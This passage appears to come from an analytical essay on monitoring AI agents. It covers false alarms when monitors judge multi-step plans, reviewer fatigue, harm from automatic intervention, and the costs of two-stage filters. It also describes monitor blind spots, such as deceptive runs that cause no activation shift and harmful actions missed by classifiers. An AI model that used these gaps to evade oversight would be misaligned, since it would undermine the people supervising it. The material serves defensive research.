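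Giving a monitor more steps to judge at once can cause similar errors even when the text is short. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), monitors reviewed one to eight planned actions before the agent carried them out. All six models distinguished good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed one or two actions. On retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 3.2% of correct plans when it reviewed one action and all of them when it reviewed eight. Much of the problem was that the monitor couldn't see the results of earlier actions in the plan, because the agent hadn't carried them out yet. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama 3.3 70B recovered about half of the possible separation between good and bad plans at eight actions, up from almost none.

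A shift score compares only two explanations at a time, so it doesn't require judging a long transcript at once. However, the agent's activations depend on everything it has read, and these experiments don't show whether harmless shifts grow as its context fills.

### Reviewers' time and attention

Reading the 1,008 alarms in the earlier example at fifteen minutes each would take 252 hours, or more than 31 hours per harmful run found. If the agent has to wait for the reviewer, its user also loses time. The time required is predictable, unlike the effect of so many false alarms on the reviewers' attention.

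Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test users' attention, a research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

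The testers worked in an environment created for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The data also come from the company that sells the classifier. Still, a monitor with many false alarms similarly presents people with a long series of harmless cases and an occasional dangerous one. Axelsson cited studies of industrial control rooms to argue that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false.

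*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a monitor that sends more runs to reviewers can make a system less safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one monitor sends reviewers 70% of harmful runs in a short queue, and they recognise 90% of those, so 63% of harmful runs are stopped. Another monitor sends 95%, but its queue is so long that tired reviewers recognise only 30% of them, so only 28.5% are stopped. A test of the monitors alone would still favour the second one.

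### Harm from stepping in

An automatic response to an alarm saves the reviewer's time but can spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted whether an agent would fail with an AUROC of 0.94 across three agents. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

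On questions that require facts from several documents, these interventions reduced the success rate of the MiniMax-M2.1 agent by about 26 to 29 percentage points and that of the GLM-4.7 agent by 0 to 4 points. On simulated household tasks, where the agents usually failed, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with three rates. The failure rate without intervention is $p$, the share of failing runs that intervention rescues is $r$, and the share of successful runs that it spoils is $d$. The change in the success rate is

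$$pr - (1-p)d,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a trial of 50 household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs but caused 56% of otherwise successful runs to fail, so it would raise the success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The expected gain in this trial was $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045$, or 4.5 percentage points. With the same rescue and spoiling rates, intervening on an agent that failed half the time would lower its success rate by 22 points.

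A better predictor would have helped only a little. Even if the system had intervened only in question-answering runs that would otherwise have failed, the gain would have been 4 to 8 points. One agent succeeded in 57% of runs without intervention, 51% with the predictor, and 49% when it was interrupted at random as often as with the predictor. In the question-answering tests, the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when an agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. This is a problem for a monitor that uses early steps as its baseline, because it also has the least data at those steps.

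These tests concern ordinary failure, where the goal is a higher success rate. An operator who wants to prevent a data leak may accept some spoiled runs, so the rule for deception has to account for the harm prevented as well as the number of successes.

### A cheap filter before a costly check

Let $H$ be the loss that the operator avoids by stopping a harmful run, $C$ the cost of halting a harmless one, and $M$ the cost of monitoring one run. The expected benefit per run is

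$$V = \pi D H - (1-\pi) F C - M.$$

In the example with 8 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, halting the agent at every alarm is worthwhile only if $H$ is more than 125 times $C$, even ignoring the resources that monitoring uses. A less drastic response lowers $C$, so more false alarms are tolerable.

A shift score takes little computation once a monitor has the features, but harmless changes of phase trigger many false alarms. Suppose the score detects 80% of harmful runs and flags 5% of harmless ones. A second check, in which a stronger model reads the run, costs \$0.50, detects 90% of harmful runs and flags 2% of harmless ones. Stopping a harmful run saves \$10,000, and halting a harmless one costs \$20. The table shows the results for 100,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, assuming the two methods make independent errors and the shift score costs nothing to compute.

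| Policy | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs halted | Cost of checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at every shift alarm | 8 | 5,000 | \$0 | −\$20,000 |
| Check every run, then halt if flagged | 9 | 2,000 | \$50,000 | \$0 |
| Check only after a shift alarm, then halt if flagged | 7.2 | 100 | \$2,500 | \$67,500 |

Using the shift score as a filter gives the best result here, although it stops the fewest harmful runs. The two methods' errors may not be independent in practice, because a confusing but harmless run could mislead both. If the second check flagged 20% instead of 2% of the harmless runs that reached it, the net benefit would fall to about \$49,500, still the highest of the three.

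If each harmful run costs more than about \$47,500, checking every run gives a higher net benefit than using the filter, because stopping the extra harmful runs is worth more than the money the filter saves. The second check also can't catch harmful runs that the filter misses, such as those where deception begins at step 1 and causes no shift. Checking a random 1% of unflagged runs would cost about \$475, but would have about a 2% chance of including either of the two harmful runs that the filter missed.

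Security teams already use similar stages. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that filter alerts, rank them, connect related ones and add context for the analyst. For AI agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of a two-stage check in a working product. A fast classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer about an action and leans towards blocking it. If it flags the action, the same model examines it again with written reasoning.

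In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage lowered this to 0.4%. Over 40 independent harmless actions, that would reduce the chance of at least one false block from 97% to 15%. But the second stage also raised the share of missed detections from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier judges single actions and doesn't look for shifts, so these figures support using stages but don't show that a shift score would make a good first stage.

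Anthropic also made each false block less disruptive. The system returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the run. A monitor that uses shift scores could go further and let the agent continue with reversible work while the second check runs, holding back only irreversible actions such as sending a message or deleting a database.
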